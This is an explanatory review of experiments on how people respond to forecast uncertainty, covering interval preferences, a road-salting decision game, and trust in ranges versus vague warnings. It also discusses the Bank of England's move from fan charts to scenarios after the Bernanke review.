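People who ask for an estimate want it to be both accurate and informative, so they may prefer a narrow range that just misses the right answer to a wide one that contains it. If the answer is 105, for example, many people would rather be told "90 to 100" than "0 to 500". In three studies reported in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, Yaniv and Foster (1995) had participants rank estimates in order of preference, and explained the results as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness.

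Yaniv and Foster (1997) later argued that researchers evaluating an interval should consider the exchange between the person who gives it and the person who uses it. They thought this could help explain why the intervals people give contain the true value too rarely. A forecaster who expects listeners to dislike vagueness has a reason to give a narrow range, even if the forecaster isn't overconfident.

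However, people don't always prefer the narrowest range. Benjamin and Budescu (2018), in *The Role of Type and Source of Uncertainty*, cite experiments in which people found moderately imprecise financial forecasts more credible than exact ones. People seem to want as much precision as they think the subject allows. The forecasts they like may differ from the ones that help them decide, and testing which ones help requires a different kind of experiment.

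### Decisions with and without probabilities

LeClerc (2014) describes in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* the road-salting experiment that Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc published in 2012. In a computer game, 304 students managed a road maintenance company for 120 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000 a night, and not salting them cost $6,000 if the temperature fell to freezing. Salting costs less in the long run whenever the chance of freezing is above one in six.

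All the students saw a forecast of the night's lowest temperature. Some also saw the chance of freezing, either as a percentage or as a number of nights out of 100. Others got a recommendation that followed the one-in-six rule exactly. The table shows how much more the students' choices would cost per night, on average, than the best possible choices. It covers the 150 students who saw the more accurate forecasts first.

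| Forecast shown | Avoidable cost per night | Trust in the forecast (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | $330 | 2.1 |
| Temperature and recommendation | $293 | 2.2 |
| Temperature and percentage | $223 | 2.6 |
| Temperature and number out of 100 | $205 | 2.8 |

The percentage reduced the avoidable cost by about 33%, and the number out of 100 by about 38%. The recommendation had no significant effect, although following it would have been the best strategy. This counts against giving decision-makers a recommended action without the probabilities behind it.

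LeClerc also doubled the standard deviation of the forecast errors for half of the nights. He then compared nights on which salting was the right choice at both levels of accuracy. Students who saw the chance of freezing salted more often when the forecasts became less accurate (72% of the time, up from 64%). The other students salted less often (58%, down from 63%). Less accurate forecasts therefore led to more caution only when they included the chance of freezing.

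However, the format made no significant difference among students who saw the less accurate forecasts first. When the chance of freezing was between 17% and 23%, just high enough to make salting worthwhile, students who saw that chance also salted less often than the others. A low probability can evidently make a risk look safe to ignore. A town council might react the same way to the 3.3% chance of a flood in the earlier example.

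The prize also encouraged gambling. Students earned $1 for every $1,000 they had left above $24,000, which is exactly what salting every night would have left them. Salting every night would therefore have won nothing, even though its avoidable cost would have averaged only $38 a night, far less than that of any group in the table. The comparison between formats is still fair because everyone faced the same prize, but real road managers would probably be more cautious than the students.

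### Trust in ranges and in vaguer warnings

Many scientists and officials fear that admitting uncertainty will cause people to trust them less. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested whether it does in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a field experiment with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website (*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, 2020). In the first experiment, some participants read that the UK had an estimated 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range of 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence saying that the number could be somewhat higher or lower.

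Across the four online experiments, adding a range reduced trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, while the vague sentence reduced it by 0.55. Trust in the people behind the number fell by only 0.03 with a range, but by 0.21 with the vague sentence. On the BBC website, a range of 3.7% to 4.1% around an unemployment rate of 3.9% made the figure seem slightly less certain but had no detectable effect on trust. A follow-up, *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, again found that unquantified warnings reduced trust in the information more than ranges did. Only one of its two studies found the same effect on trust in the source.

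One of the online experiments also varied the size of the uncertainty, making the range half or twice as wide and changing the wording of the vague sentence to match. This had no significant effect on how uncertain people thought the number was. Trust was slightly higher with the smallest uncertainty than with the original, but not significantly lower with the largest. A forecaster who doubles the width of an interval may therefore lose little trust, but readers may not notice the change. Van der Bles and colleagues suggest that people may need context to tell whether a range is wide.

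These experiments concerned estimates of present or past facts. Lauren Howe, Jon Krosnick and colleagues tested a forecast, telling 1,174 American adults that scientists expected the sea to rise by about four feet over the next 100 years. Adding that the rise could be as little as one foot or as much as seven increased the share of people with high trust in scientists by 7.9 percentage points, according to Stanford News' *Stanford research shows how uncertainty in scientific predictions can help and harm* (2019).

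Half of the participants also read that storm surge could make the effects worse in unpredictable ways. The share with high trust was 4.9 percentage points lower among them than among people who had read only the single estimate. The warning resembles a forecaster's admission that the list of models leaves something out. The result suggests that forecasters would keep more trust by putting bounds on such possibilities, but if the bounds are guesses, the extra trust could be a mistake.

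### Can readers tell structural uncertainty apart?

Very few experiments separate doubt about a model's structure from other uncertainty. Benjamin and Budescu did so with 130 students, who read two experts' projections of sea-level rise for ports in southern California. Some students read that the experts had used the same model, and others that they had used different models. The researchers separately varied whether the experts had used the same starting conditions. Neither change had a significant effect on the students' estimates, their confidence or how much they would pay for insurance against a wrong estimate.

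This is weak evidence that readers don't care about structural uncertainty. The study changed only the description of the models, not the projections. It had about 65 students in each half of the comparison, so it could also have missed a modest effect. A second study, with 937 usable responses, did not repeat this comparison.

The way the experts disagreed had a clearer effect. In the first study, every student saw three pairs of projections, with each pair running from 10 to 40 inches overall. The table shows the average width of the range the students then considered likely.

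| Experts' projections (inches) | Students' own range (inches) | Confidence (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Both 10 to 40 | 23.3 | 4.3 |
| 10 and 40 | 21.7 | 3.8 |
| 10 to 25, and 25 to 40 | 20.1 | 4.0 |

The last pair, which resembles a report that gives each model its own parametric interval, led to the narrowest ranges. The second study used 30 different pairs of this mixed kind and found the same order, with average ranges of 17.8, 17.0 and 15.8 inches. Readers who see the models separately, as Cox preferred, may therefore underestimate the full spread more than readers who see one combined range. But the combined range hides the disagreement between the models, and that disagreement affects the value of further research, as in the flood example.

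Professionals may react differently. Benjamin and Budescu describe an earlier study in which insurers saw risk estimates from two modelling firms. For catastrophic risks such as floods, the insurers tended to charge more when the firms disagreed than when both gave the same range. For house fires, they tended to do the opposite. How a forecaster presents uncertainty can therefore affect prices as well as opinions.

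Readers can also misunderstand a chart that shows only the differences between forecasters. In *Anchors aweigh*, McMahon, Naylor and colleagues (2026) showed 300 members of the British public and 75 experts inflation forecasts in several formats, including a dot plot of nine forecasters' central forecasts. Many people took the dot plot to mean that there was little uncertainty about inflation, but it left out each forecast's own likely error, as the reference interval for the 1986 oil price did.

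### The Bank of England's fan charts

The Bank of England introduced the fan chart in 1993, in its first *Inflation Report*. A fan chart surrounds the central forecast with shaded bands that usually widen as the forecast horizon lengthens. Each band covers an additional, stated share of the probability. The Bank based its charts on past forecast errors and the judgement of its Monetary Policy Committee, which sets interest rates.

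In the speech *Central reservations*, Taylor (2026), a member of that committee, defends the fan chart but criticises how the Bank used it. Taylor said the Bank had mixed probabilities based on past performance with ad hoc judgements, and that the central forecast and the skew (how far the fan leaned to one side) were sometimes wrong. Suppose past errors imply a 90% band of 1.6 percentage points on either side of the forecast, and the committee widens it to 2 points. The extra width might reflect doubt about the model, an unusual risk or general unease. A reader who sees only the final band can't tell which, or check whether the adjustment improved calibration.

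In July 2023, after very large errors in its inflation forecasts, the Bank of England announced that Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, would review its forecasting. His review appeared in April 2024 with 12 recommendations, and the Bank committed to acting on all of them (Bank of England, 2024). The eleventh was to eliminate the fan charts (reproduced in Climate Econometrics, *The Bernanke Review Overview and Data*). Bernanke thought they had weak conceptual foundations, added little to what the Bank could say more directly and received little public attention. He also recommended putting less emphasis on the central forecast and publishing more alternative scenarios, showing how the economy might develop under different assumptions.

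City AM's *Bank of England commits to ‘once in a generation’ reform* noted that the fans had also been getting wider. But despite the large errors, *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) found that the Bank's central inflation forecasts were accurate compared with common benchmarks. Taylor added that changes in energy prices and other global factors explained much of the largest error, in late 2022. That error came mainly from scenario inputs, which a better model of the British economy could not have corrected.

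A fan chart is also a poor way to show two distinct possibilities. Suppose inflation is equally likely to settle near 2% or near 6%, with a standard deviation of half a point in each case. A fan centred on the average would be darkest around 4%, but the chance of inflation between 3% and 5% is only about 2%. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation owned by central banks, gives a similar real example in *Evolving approaches to monetary policy communication in the face of uncertainty* (2026). In 2021 and 2022, nobody knew whether high inflation would soon pass or lead to a spiral of rising wages and prices. A plot with two peaks would show both possibilities, so the problem is the fan format rather than the use of a combined distribution.

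### Scenarios in place of the fan

The Bank has since removed the fan chart. In February 2026 it still published a central projection, with scenarios alongside it. That projection had inflation at 2% in April, but the actual figure was 2.8%, almost entirely because of an energy shock. The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) for April contained no central forecast, which according to Taylor had happened only once before in recent memory, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. Instead, the Bank published three scenarios:

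| Scenario | Energy prices | Later effects on wages and other prices |
|---|---|---|
| A | As markets expected | Small |
| B | More persistent rise | Moderate |
| C | Severe rise | Strong |

The scenarios changed two structural assumptions at once, the path of energy prices and how the economy responds to it. Taylor pointed out that this made the two effects hard for readers to separate. He presented all nine combinations, which showed that how wages and prices respond made little difference in the first year but mattered more in the second and third.

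The Bank gave no probabilities for the three scenarios. Its staff had used option prices to place the energy prices in scenario C at roughly the 95th percentile, but that figure did not cover how likely the strong effect on wages was. The report therefore had the weakness Donnelly saw in showing models without saying how plausible they are. Taylor suggested adding some guidance on probabilities. He also repeated a warning from Charles Goodhart, a former committee member, that readers may wrongly assume the middle of three scenarios is the most likely.

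The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report July 2026* (2026) again included a central projection alongside scenarios. Taylor had argued in June that scenarios need a central forecast to depart from, and that removing the fan chart did not remove the uncertainty.

Most central banks have not followed the Bank of England in giving up fan charts. Of the 25 that BIS surveyed, almost 75% published them in 2025, only slightly fewer than in 2019. The share publishing scenarios rose from about 25% before the pandemic to about 45%, so many banks have added scenarios while keeping their fan charts.

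### Bands based only on past errors

The US Federal Reserve, whose 2007 unemployment projection missed badly, publishes typical forecast errors based on the previous twenty years. Unlike the Bank of England's old fan charts, these don't depend on policymakers' current judgement of the risks, so outsiders can recompute them.

After a shock, though, a large error in the record can make the bands too wide. Suppose a bank has twenty annual errors with a typical size of one percentage point, measured by the root mean square. If an error of five points replaces one of the ordinary ones, the typical size rises to about 1.5 points. The bands become almost 50% wider and stay that way for two decades, until the extreme year drops out of the record. BIS shows a similar effect on a fan chart for economic growth when the data include the pandemic. A bank can leave such years out, but it must then judge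 which ones to omit, and a mechanical rule was meant to avoid that kind of judgement.

### Testing fan charts after a forecast fails

McMahon and colleagues ran a second experiment with 1,600 people in the UK. Participants gave their expectations for inflation, then updated them after seeing a central bank forecast, shown as either a single line or a fan chart. They then learned that inflation had missed the forecast and saw a revised forecast in the same format. The researchers varied the size and direction of the miss and paid participants for accuracy.

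At first, the single line kept expectations slightly closer to the central bank's forecast than the fan chart did. After the forecast missed, expectations moved away from the bank's target, especially if inflation had also done so, but the fan chart considerably reduced this effect. Participants also underestimated how uncertain inflation was, and the fan charts made their estimates more realistic. They learned most from fans that covered 90% of outcomes instead of 70%, so in this case people did respond to a wider interval.

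The first experiment helps explain why: half of the public thought that a single line showed little uncertainty, when it gave no information about uncertainty. People who read a forecast that way are likely to be more surprised when it fails. But the fan charts in these experiments described invented economies, and the researchers didn't vary whether the uncertainty came from noise, parameters or the choice of model.

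McMahon and colleagues also did not test scenarios, which the Bank has featured more prominently since Bernanke's review. The Bank's own experience can't isolate the effect of scenarios, because the energy shock and other changes to its reports came at about the same time. Researchers could test this directly by showing some people a fan chart and others scenarios A, B and C, then telling both groups that inflation had turned out higher than in any of the scenarios. They could then compare the groups' trust in the Bank, inflation expectations and decisions.
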